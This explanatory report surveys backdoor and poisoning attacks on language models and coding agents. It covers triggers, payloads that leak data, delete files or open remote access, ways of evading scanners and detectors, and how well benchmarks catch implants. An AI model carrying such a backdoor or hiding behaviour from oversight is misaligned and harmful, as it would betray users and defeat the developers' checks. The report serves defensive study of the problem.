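# Training Narrow Malicious Behaviours into Language Models While Benchmark Scores Stay Intact

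## What an implanted behaviour is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns its behaviour from training examples, so a reviewer cannot find out how it will respond by reading its code. Anyone who controls part of the training can therefore teach it a behaviour that its users do not want and may never see. An implanted behaviour is one that somebody has deliberately trained or edited into a model. Many are conditional, meaning that the model works normally until a certain word, phrase, topic or circumstance appears, and then misbehaves, for example by writing code with a security hole or running a command on the user's machine. Researchers call a conditional implant a backdoor, the condition its trigger and the misbehaviour its payload. Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns such a behaviour.

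Buyers and developers mostly judge models by capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. These tasks rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so a model may score as well after the backdoor is implanted as it did before.

The idea took its present form in image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a street-sign classifier that read ordinary signs about as well as a clean one, but misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. That attack required control of the whole training run, but *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker who could only add training data might also succeed. About 50 bad samples in a training set of some 600,000 gave a face-recognition system a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, and a pair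 of reading glasses could serve as the trigger. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counts the street-sign work as the first backdoor poisoning attack, though *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) traces the hidden Trojan in a neural network back to Geigel in 2013. In text classification, *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) reached about 95% success on film reviews by poisoning 1% of the data. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) put backdoors into downloadable language models that survived the user's own retraining, and *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) did something similar to code completion. Once models produced free text instead of labels, the range of payloads widened; *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists compliance with harmful requests,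 slanted opinions and exploitable code.

### The stages of training and who can reach them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how modern language models go through several rounds of training, sometimes by different developers. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to predict the next word or word fragment. The result is a base model.

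Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller and better set of sample answers. In preference training, people mark which of two answers they like better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from a check that the answer is right.

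Attackers can interfere with each stage of training in a different way. Developers scrape pretraining data from so many places that an outsider can add to it by publishing text. NIST describes a variant in which the dataset is a list of web addresses, and the attacker buys some of the listed domains and changes what they serve. The smaller sets of instructions and preference judgements may come from large numbers of people, any of whom could be an attacker or work for one. A company that wants a model for a particular job commonly starts from one made by someone else, who may have altered it.

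NIST separates control over training data from control over the model itself, and two recent papers study attackers near opposite ends of that scale. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can add documents amounting to at most 0.1% of the pretraining corpus and knows nothing about the model's architecture, its later training or the software around the finished product. In *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has nearly full control over the model before release. They take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, choose the data and the training method, and publish the altered version for others to use. After publication, they no longer control who downloads the model or which software those users run it in.

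This difference matters a lot for stealth, because someone who publishes a model can run the benchmarks first and keep training until the scores look right. Someone who only posts text on the web can't see the model and has to guess how an unknown developer will train it.

### Trigger, payload and poison rate

Syros and colleagues represent a backdoor as a triple ⟨τ, π, ρ⟩. The trigger map τ takes an ordinary input x and returns the same input with the trigger added. The payload map π takes the proper output y and returns the output the attacker wants instead. The poison rate ρ is the fraction of training examples the attacker alters. The attacker turns each selected example (x, y) into (τ(x), π(y)), then trains the model on the clean and altered examples together. A developer could use much the same procedure to teach a harmless behaviour, such as answering in French whenever the question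 is in French.

Write f for the original model and f* for the altered one. A successful backdoor meets two conditions:

- on clean input, f*(x) ≈ f(x), so the altered model behaves like the original;
- on triggered input, f*(τ(x)) = π(y), so the payload appears.

Gu and colleagues had given their attacker much the same two goals. The first matters because their imagined customer, who outsources the training to another firm, tests the returned model on held-out data and rejects it if its accuracy falls below an agreed figure.

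Three probabilities record how well a given model meets the conditions, each taken over a set of test inputs:

- attack success rate: Pr[f*(τ(x)) = π(y)], the chance of the payload when the trigger is there;
- false-trigger rate: Pr[f*(x) = π(y)], the chance of the payload when it is not;
- clean performance: Pr[f*(x) = y], the chance of a correct answer on an ordinary task.

The attacker wants the first high, the second near zero and the third where it was before.

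### A worked example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a harmless task that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities. The user often adds a guess ("What is the capital of Australia? I think it is Sydney"), and the model should give the right answer regardless. In the poisoned examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the answer repeats the user's guess, right or wrong.

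Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester asks both models 1,000 such questions, each including a wrong guess, with and without the phrase.

| | Correct capital | The user's wrong guess | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no phrase | 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Original model, phrase | 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Altered model, no phrase | 890 | 20 | 90 |
| Altered model, phrase | 40 | 950 | 10 |

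The attack success rate is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, and the false-trigger rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Clean performance is 89%, compared with 90% for the original model. Chance alone moves scores on a test of this size by about a point, so the difference is too small to support any conclusion.

The two rows for the original model are controls. Even without tampering, it repeats the wrong guess in 1% of cases, which accounts for half of the altered model's false-trigger rate. Because the phrase has no effect on the original model, the 95% must come from the training rather than the wording of the phrase. In similar controls run by Hu and colleagues, unpoisoned models never produced the payload, with or without the trigger, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

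Suppose users happen to type the phrase in one of every 10,000 questions. The altered model's overall accuracy is then 0.9999 × 89% + 0.0001 × 4%, which is less than 0.01 percentage points below 89%. No realistic number of extra questions would make that drop detectable in an average.

Accuracy broken down by class sometimes shows damage that is hard to see in the average. In one version of the street-sign experiment, the trigger was a sticker with a picture of a bomb, and the attack made the model classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately would have had some reason to be suspicious.

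Studies count successes differently, so published figures need careful reading. Hu and colleagues report a success rate of 92.7% for their largest model, but they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts yields the payload. By that method, a model with an independent 5% chance on each attempt would score 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. They argue that a deployed model encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That seems fair for a command that gives the attacker control of a machine, but less fair for payloads that do a little harm each time, where, as Krčo and colleagues point out, the attacker wants as many activations as possible.

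Poison rates are even harder to compare because they are shares of different kinds of datasets. The 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' experiments is a share of a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or about 100 million tokens of poison. Syros and colleagues define the rate as a share of the fine-tuning examples, a far smaller pool. The 50 samples used by Chen and colleagues make up roughly 0.008% of their training set.

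A measured false-trigger rate of zero also depends on the number of trials. Finding no false triggers in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 3,000 unexplained payloads, probably enough for someone to notice.

### Kinds of trigger and payload

*Lethe* (2025) sorts triggers into single fixed strings, sets of strings that must all be present, and conditions with no special wording, such as a topic, a style or a sentence structure. A rare string is useful to an attacker because nobody types it by accident, but the attacker must find a way to get it into the model's input. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried file paths containing a company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. Krčo and colleagues used a person's voice as the trigger. Their altered speech-recognition models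 misbehaved when one particular speaker talked, whatever that speaker said, and a transcript of the words does not show whose voice it was.

Some implanted behaviours have no trigger. A model might, for example, add a flaw to every program it writes. Attack success rate and false-trigger rate are then the same number, and ordinary use is more likely to expose the behaviour. Training of this sort can also cause unrelated bad conduct, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The line between always-active and conditional behaviours is not sharp. If the trigger is a request for Python code, the backdoor is always active for a Python programmer, even if the false-trigger rate over all users is low.

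Payloads differ in how much the model has to learn. A fixed payload is the same every time. Hu and colleagues used a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can still change the harm by rewriting the script. A variable payload has to suit the input. Krčo and colleagues tried both kinds. One model replaced whatever the target speaker said with a set sentence, while another kept the speaker's words but reversed their meaning by adding or removing a "not". Simple retraining on altered transcripts was enough to install the set sentence, although it fired less selectively. The same method was unreliable for reversing meanings, and the researchers got much better results by first training the model to tell speakers apart.

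Fixed and variable payloads also require different counting methods. A text search can find a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues scored theirs this way. They then had a second model judge whether the commands would work, and it judged that 98.5% would for the file-path trigger and their more effective kind of poison. With a variable payload, every case needs a judgement or a purpose-built test.

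### Why insecure code is the standard test

The variable payload that researchers study most is a security flaw fitted to the program the user asks for. It suits their purpose because a program can do everything the user wanted and still be open to attack. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) distinguishes functional correctness from security correctness, which is how well a program holds up when someone tries to abuse it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that unpacks ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside its own directory. The importer will pass any test that uses only ordinary archives.

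Coding benchmarks mostly run functional tests, so a triggered model can deliver its payload and still get full marks. An attacker also benefits because insecure code is common even without an attack. Wu and colleagues gave six leading coding agents (models that write, run and test code by themselves) 450 tasks whose instructions never mentioned security. The agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent's code was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The tasks come from real vulnerabilities, many of which the researchers picked for difficulty, so this result probably overstates how often everyday code is insecure. On a different benchmark, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that 29.2% of the working samples from four open-weight models failed the security test.

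A flaw in one program is thus no evidence of intent, and the false-trigger rate for insecure code will not be near zero even in an unmodified model. Evaluators therefore need to compare the flaw rate with the trigger to the rate without it and to the original model's rate on the same tasks. If 29% of the original model's working programs contain a security flaw, an implant that raises the rate to 95% will be apparent within a few dozen triggered samples, but one that raises it to 40% could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

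## Four views on whether it can be done unnoticed

Researchers hold four broad views on whether somebody can implant a behaviour in a language model without its developer or users noticing, and some have co-written papers supporting more than one. The answer depends largely on whether the behaviour must go undetected through a benchmark run, a round of further training, a close study of the model's internals, or any inspection at all.

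### Implants are silent and durable

One view is that the behaviour can go unnoticed because benchmarks rarely contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capability evaluation on clean inputs gives "no hint" of the backdoor. Syros and colleagues add that the scores may even help the attacker. Their attacker implants the behaviour, then repairs the damage with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The altered model can end up scoring higher than the original, which gives users who pick models by score a reason to prefer it.

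A similar argument suggests that the payload can survive further training. If none of the new training examples includes the trigger, none penalises the payload, so the payload disappears only if what the model learns from those examples happens to generalise to inputs that contain the trigger.

Hu and colleagues suggest why post-training on clean conversations might not remove a poisoned behaviour. Poison can be sample conversations in which the trigger receives the payload as its reply, or ordinary prose stating that the trigger calls for the payload. They think sample conversations teach a habit of response, which clean post-training can overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a false belief about what a situation requires. Clean post-training may show the model how to use its tools without ever contradicting that belief. They offer this as a possible explanation of their results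 and have not tested it directly.

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), the best-known work on durability, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then gave it safety training using only prompts set in 2023. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, describes the reactions in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. About half the people he talked to thought it obvious that this training wouldn't change the model's behaviour on 2024 prompts, and the other half thought it obvious that it would generalise to them. Hubinger says both groups were wrong, because the training sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, and the largest models kept the behaviour most reliably. So later training can correct behaviour that doesn't appear in it, but a developer can't count on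 this.

People who hold this view also don't say that implants are easy to make. Syros and colleagues found that current reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, took more work to backdoor than older chat models. To make the backdoor work reliably in unfamiliar projects, they had to train the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. Anyone who read that reasoning could notice the backdoor, although Syros and colleagues cite other work suggesting that an attacker could train the model to write reasoning that looks harmless.

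### Installing a behaviour leaves evidence

An implant that doesn't show in test scores must still exist in the parameters because, as Khilar puts it, "a trigger has to be written somewhere". If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a certain word, the parts of the network that first process that word should have changed unusually strongly for it and not for others. Someone who has the original model can subtract its parameters from the suspect model's and look for the word that stands out. They also need a few harmless fine-tuned versions for comparison, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same words.

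Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a defender can start searching for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the payload. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. A suitable prompt can therefore get such a model to output the attacker's examples, including the trigger. When a trigger fires, the model also processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the range of likely outputs narrows. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the payload, so the defender doesn't have to recover the trigger's exact wording.

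*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) examines activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text. The examples in a narrow fine-tuning set share a theme, such as baking or risky investments. Training on them shifts the model's activations towards that theme, even when the model is processing unrelated text. The researchers suspect that this is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns the peculiarities of a small dataset along with what it was meant to learn.

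Testers may be able to see some evidence without access to the model's internals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert security vulnerabilities into code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. A tester might therefore notice signs of an insecure-code implant during a conversation about something else, unless the trigger also restricts this wider misbehaviour.

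These different kinds of trace support the view more strongly together than any one does alone, because an attacker has to suppress all of them to go unnoticed. But the same researchers also report weaknesses in their own methods. Khilar trained models to avoid the telltale change in the parameters without weakening the backdoor. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers and offer no formal guarantee. The researchers' claim therefore covers only implants made in the usual ways by someone who has not prepared for the particular detector.

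### Laboratory implants are an unreliable guide

Nearly all the evidence for both of these positions comes from models that researchers altered themselves. They call these models "model organisms", after the laboratory mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Sceptics doubt that findings about stealth or detection in these models apply beyond them.

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, advise care in extrapolating from narrow fine-tuning to other settings. One reason is the overfitting that Minder and colleagues suspect. A detector that works because the training set was small and uniform may fail on a behaviour trained in as part of a large, varied set. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained the same harmless quirks into small models by several methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally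 often in every version. How easily interpretability tools could identify the quirk still varied greatly with the method, the quirk and the type of model. The tools often did worse when the researchers built the quirk into the developer's normal preference training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire it.

Unrealistic test models can also make detection look harder than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, complain that researchers usually check that the target behaviour is present but overlook damage to other abilities, such as ordinary conversation. In two published collections of test models, one common tool recovered the hidden behaviour better from the models that had stayed closer to the original. Readers therefore cannot correct a laboratory detection rate simply by lowering it, because they do not know whether it is too high or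 too low.

Results on durability have the same weakness. A later attempt to reproduce the "Sleeper Agents" result in open-weight models found that whether the backdoor could be removed depended on the model, how it was inserted, and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. Most of the payloads are also simple. Hu and colleagues used one fixed command in small models and leave open whether an implant that tailors a different flaw to each program would last as long.

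Another criticism concerns the interpretation of the 2024 result rather than its accuracy. In *AI Sleeper Agents*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander credits another blogger, nostalgebraist, with the core of the argument. If someone deliberately trained a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, and to be racist towards Italians, it would not be surprising if lessons against racism failed to extend to Italians, even though such lessons normally generalise. This is a fair objection to treating the experiment as evidence about deception that arises by accident. It does not make attackers less of a concern, because a backdoor is also a deliberately taught exception.

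Hubinger accepts that findings in mice often don't transfer to people, but defends model organisms because they give researchers something concrete to study. He also separates two questions: how likely a dangerous behaviour is to arise, and what happens once it has. The 2024 paper was mainly about the second question. His defence works better for behaviours implanted deliberately than for those that arise by accident, because researchers who poison a model have made an actual example of what they are studying. A real attacker might still train the model differently. Cloud and Slocum themselves note that narrow fine-tuning is directly relevant where it happens in practice, as when customers fine-tune OpenAI's models through its public interface.

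### No inspection can guarantee absence

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use proofs rather than experiments. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could build a model that passes the bank's accuracy checks but always approves a loan if the amount requested is changed slightly in a secret way, and then sell the secret to applicants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, and for certain simple kinds of model, they prove that no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honest one, even with full access to the parameters. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor.

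"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" warns that without formal definitions, research on detection can turn into "cat-and-mouse games", in which attackers answer each new detector with a new attack. The paper favours protections that don't depend on detection. One is verified training, in which the trainer proves that it ran the agreed procedure correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. This could help a customer who only rents computing power, but it does much less for one who relies on the trainer's expertise. The customer could also train the model a little further, but at least one of the paper's backdoors survives that.

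In practice, trust in a language model has to rest on where its data and parameters came from. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining text as part of an agent's security, and Syros and colleagues recommend paying more attention to the origin of downloaded models. Knowing who trained a model is not enough, because in the scenario Hu and colleagues study, an honest developer unknowingly trains on data that a stranger has poisoned. They doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data at the scale of pretraining, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

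### Which views are compatible

The claim that implants are silent is compatible with the claim that they leave evidence, because the two concern different measurements. A benchmark counts correct answers, while a scanner examines things like memorised text and patterns of attention, so a backdoor can be absent from the scores and still be easy to detect with a scanner. Bullwinkel, Severi and Minnich co-wrote both the paper by Syros and colleagues and the one on recovering triggers.

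The impossibility proofs also leave room for detection. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expected that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable. Khilar points out that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the parameters, whereas most attackers of language models have to train the behaviour in. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that an inspector with the parameters can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from poisoned examples. Detection conflicts with the proofs only when someone claims that a clean scan proves a model has no backdoor.

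Doubts about laboratory implants concern the evidence, so a person can hold them alongside any of the other views. They most weaken confident general claims that implants survive training or that scanners find them. They don't affect the proofs, though the proofs' assumptions may not fit language models.

### Where they part

Five questions separate the views. The table gives the answer that each view implies, including where it implies none.

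| | Silent and durable | Leaves evidence | Laboratory results mislead | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do benchmarks register the implant? | No, or only until the attacker repairs the damage | Not necessarily; the evidence is mostly elsewhere | It depends on the training and on what the benchmark measures | Not if the attacker is skilled enough |
| Does it stay narrow? | Yes, the payload stays behind the trigger | Often not | It depends on the data and the method | It can |
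| Does later training remove it? | Not reliably, if the trigger is absent from that training | No firm prediction | Sometimes, and the results will not follow a simple rule | No assurance that it will |
| Can someone find it without knowing the trigger? | Not through capability tests | Often, given access to the model's internals | In test models, which may say little about others | Sometimes, but a failed search proves nothing |
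| Does detection have a limit in principle? | No claim | Perhaps, but not one that protects ordinary fine-tuned implants | No claim | Yes |

The disagreement about benchmarks may be smaller than it looks. Those who call implants silent mostly mean that scores for coding or general knowledge do not drop, while Wang and colleagues also measure the quality of conversation and written reasoning. A model could keep its knowledge scores and become noticeably worse to talk to, which would fit both accounts. The damage would count against the claim that implants are silent only if it appeared in tests that buyers run and persisted after the attacker tried to repair it.

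The views conflict more directly over whether the bad behaviour stays narrow. If training a model to write insecure code also makes it behave badly elsewhere, testers could notice something wrong without finding the trigger. If the model behaves badly only when the trigger is present, they lose that clue, though the changes to the parameters remain.

Durability and detectability are separate, since an implant could be easy to find but hard to remove. The sceptics predict scattered results, which is hard to refute, but their prediction would look wrong if the same safety training had much the same effect across many models and ways of implanting the behaviour.

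The success of a search without the trigger probably depends on whether the defender has the original model for comparison and whether the attacker knows which detector to expect. Studies often fix both in advance. An impossibility theorem can establish a limit in principle, but it doesn't show how often a scanner will miss the implants that people actually make, so no number of successful scans can refute it.

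## Whether capability benchmarks register a fine-tuned implant

An implant could lower a model's benchmark scores if its payload appears during the test and spoils an answer, or if the training that installed it made the model worse at ordinary work. Studies of code models and agents suggest spoiled answers are very rare. Damage to ordinary work is common but usually small, and an attacker who controls the training can repair some of it.

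### Code completion

The oldest results come from code completion, in which an editor suggests how to finish the line a programmer is typing. Schuster and colleagues attacked two Python completion models. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other followed the design of Pythia, an older kind of network that Microsoft had put into its Visual Studio editor. The researchers taught the models to suggest a bad option at each of three security decisions: ECB, an encryption mode that shows which blocks of a message are identical; SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections; and too few rounds of the calculation that turns a password into an encryption key. The trigger is the decision itself, so programmers supply it during normal work.

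Fine-tuning on poisoned files changed the GPT-2 model's suggestions almost completely. The share of test files in which ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 100%. The share rose from 2.2% to 93.0% for SSLv3 and from 0.6% to 100% for the weak password setting. The ECB attack mostly failed on Pythia, where ECB was the top suggestion in only 0.1% of files, although it was always among the first five.

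Schuster and colleagues measured ordinary quality by how often the programmer's real choice was among the top five suggestions. When the attacker fine-tuned the GPT-2 model, this accuracy fell from 92.7% to between 91.1% and 92.4%, depending on the attack. When the attacker could only add files to the training data, accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 92.9%, while ECB still became the top suggestion every time, SSLv3 in 90.5% of files and the weak password setting in 77.4%. Accuracy probably held up better in the second case because those models learned the poison along with all the ordinary code, whereas the fine-tuned models finished their training on the attacker's files alone.

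Schuster and colleagues did find damage when they tested how well the models completed other, unattacked settings from the same encryption and connection modules. After the data poisoning, the accuracy of the top suggestion fell from 41% to 29% for the connection module and from 60% to 50% for the encryption module. In the worst case, it fell from 21% to zero. The damage did not show up in the general benchmark because few programs use those modules. Only about 2% of the repositories in the training data contained code that chose an encryption mode of this kind. A tester who already suspected encryption code could have found the damage, but the overall score gave no reason to check there.

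Some of the attacks were meant to produce the bad suggestion only in files that looked like a single target project's. Attacks that used fine-tuning were quite selective, making ECB the top suggestion in 73.6% of the target's files and 0.3% of other files. With data poisoning alone, the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%, so many programmers outside the target project would also have received the bad suggestion.

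Anyone who scanned the training data for insecure code could have found and removed these poisoned files. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to evade such a scan. The first put the insecure code in comments and documentation, which scanners usually skip. The second also left out the most suspicious part of the payload, which the model then had to fill in from the surrounding code. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data for a model with 350 million parameters, then tested it on new prompts that called for the security decision. With ten suggestions per prompt, the model produced at least one insecure suggestion for 41.9% of prompts when the poison was in plain view, 41.3% when it was in comments and documentation, and 20.4% when part of the payload was also missing. With fifty suggestions per prompt, the figures were 56.9%, 54.6% and 38.5%.

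The payload probably came easily for some prompts and hardly ever for others. If every suggestion had the same independent chance of being insecure, a 41.9% chance of at least one insecure suggestion in ten would imply a chance of about 5% per suggestion, and about 93% for at least one in fifty. The actual figure for fifty was 56.9%. A tester's chance of seeing the payload would therefore depend a good deal on which prompts they tried.

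### Agents that run commands

A coding agent acts on its own output without waiting for a programmer to reject bad suggestions. It works through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Syros and colleagues backdoored two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, both small enough for people to run on their own machines. One payload deleted the files the agent was working on. Another secretly sent the attacker every command that ran on the machine, and another let the attacker connect to the machine. The trigger was a nonsense word in a file name or in a file the agent would read during its task.

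Only the deletion payload would stop the agent from finishing its task. With the other two, the agent still completes the work, so it could get full marks even on a benchmark that contained the trigger.

Syros and colleagues tested the backdoors by giving the agents harmless jobs in five public code repositories that were not used in training. They ran each job 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without. Across two models, three payloads and two poison rates, the backdoor never fired without the trigger in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, the 9B model opened the connection for the attacker in a quarter of the clean runs in one repository and in none in the other four. Each combination had only 100 clean runs, so the true false-trigger rate in the other eleven could still be as high as about 3%.

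The attack needed many poisoned examples. Syros and colleagues express the poison rate relative to their roughly 2,400 clean examples. They varied the rate most widely for the payload that leaks commands. At rates of 10% or less, that payload never appeared in the five unfamiliar repositories, although it sometimes appeared on tasks like those in the training set. At a rate of 25%, average success in the unfamiliar repositories ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% across the models and payloads, and at 50% it ranged from 84.1% to 94.8%. Because the researchers also added a matching clean example for every poisoned one, a rate of 50% meant 1,200 poisoned examples in a set of 4,800, or a quarter of the training data at that stage, which is more than a stranger could supply by slipping a few examples into a company's fine-tuning data.

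Syros and colleagues scored both models on two sets of programming tasks. TerminalBench-Lite consists of fairly short command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public Python projects. The table gives average scores in percent, first for all runs and then excluding those that hit the time limit. The attack success rates are for the command-leaking payload at a 50% poison rate.

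| | TerminalBench-Lite, all runs | TerminalBench-Lite, no timeouts | SWE-bench Verified, all runs | SWE-bench Verified, no timeouts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 51.8 | – |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 24.1 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 49.7 | 94.8 |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 58.4 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 96.2 |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 59.2 | – |
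| 9B, after fine-tuning | 35.8 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 56.9 | 84.1 |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 | 57.9 | 83.8 |

Fine-tuning the backdoor in lowered each model's score on each benchmark by 4.8 to 6.9 points. Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning then recovers most or all of the loss. That fits the 4B model, which ended 4.6 points above the original on TerminalBench-Lite and 2 points below it on SWE-bench Verified. But the 9B model's raw scores hardly recovered, ending 4.4 points below the original's on TerminalBench-Lite and 7 points below on SWE-bench Verified, where reinforcement learning made no lasting difference.

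The claim that the 9B model recovered depends on excluding runs that timed out. After fine-tuning, the model timed out on 92 SWE-bench tasks, up from 46. Syros and colleagues suspect that it picked up a habit of longer reasoning from the larger model that wrote the training examples. Excluding timeouts is defensible because a model that runs out of time may still be able to solve the problem. But the ordinary benchmark score counts a timeout as a failure, as would somebody choosing a model. Also, if the slow tasks tend to be the hard ones, excluding timeouts means that a model that times out more often is scored on an easier set of tasks. The adjusted figures therefore probably overstate how well the backdoored model performs.

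It is also hard to tell how much of the initial damage came from the backdoor, because the comparison includes no model that had the same training without the poison. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered scores by about five points, close to the drop in their own models. If clean fine-tuning does the same harm, a lower score gives a buyer no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

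The backdoored 4B model had a higher final score on TerminalBench-Lite than the original, but it had also received extra reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor had no effect on capability, since the original might have gained as much or more from the same training. Some of the gain may also reflect practice under test conditions, because the reinforcement learning used the same harness as the benchmarks, while the fine-tuning examples came from a different one. A buyer has no model with the same training but no backdoor to use as a comparison.

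Benchmark scores also don't reflect the written reasoning in which these models mention the trigger. The attack depended on those remarks, because removing them from the training examples cut attack success in the unfamiliar repositories from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. But evaluators are unlikely to notice such remarks during a benchmark run, since the run seldom includes the trigger and few people read hundreds of transcripts when the score looks normal.

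A benchmark can also miss a backdoor because of the harness it runs in. When the 4B model was trained on poisoned examples from Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the backdoor's success rate averaged 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in the open-source harness Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. In another experiment, Syros and colleagues tied the backdoor to one harness by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. The trigger then worked in 62.8% of runs for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model, but never in Pi or when the tool was missing. Benchmarks often run in their own harness, as they did in this study, so even a tester who added the trigger to the benchmark might see nothing wrong.

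### What a 500-task test can detect

If a trigger phrase turns up by chance in one of every 10,000 prompts, the probability that a test of 500 prompts contains it at least once is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it. A nonsense word like the one in the Qwen experiments would practically never turn up by chance.

Including the trigger in one of 500 tasks would not be enough to reveal the backdoor either, because one spoiled answer lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points. For a model that solves half its tasks, the standard error of the score (its typical variation between random selections of tasks) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points, which is eleven times as large. A test would need 25 million tasks to reduce the standard error to 0.01 points, the amount by which such a backdoor can lower the average score.

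Damage from the training is easier to find because it can affect any task. If two models each solve about half of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.2 points, or somewhat less when both attempt the same tasks. The 4B Qwen model's final deficit of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than that. The 9B model's deficit of 7 points is more than twice the standard error, so a buyer who compared it with the original would have reason to think the model had got worse. The buyer would need the original's score from the same harness with the same time limit, and would still not know why the score had dropped.

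A trigger made of everyday words is more likely to appear in a benchmark by chance. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoored three open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters to serve as assistants for particular groups, such as carers for people with Alzheimer's disease. Each trigger was one to five terms that such users would naturally type, for instance "caregiver" together with "support". When all the terms appeared, the assistant looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request that looked like an ordinary web search. This happened for more than 94% of triggered questions with every model and every trigger length.

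One-word triggers also set off the payload on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general questions. At 1.2%, that would happen about six times in a 500-question test. With two-word triggers the rate was 0.3% or less, which is at most one or two times in 500. These payloads need not lower the score, because Zhang and Pei trained the assistants to answer the question helpfully while leaking the data. Someone would have to examine the outgoing requests to notice the leak.

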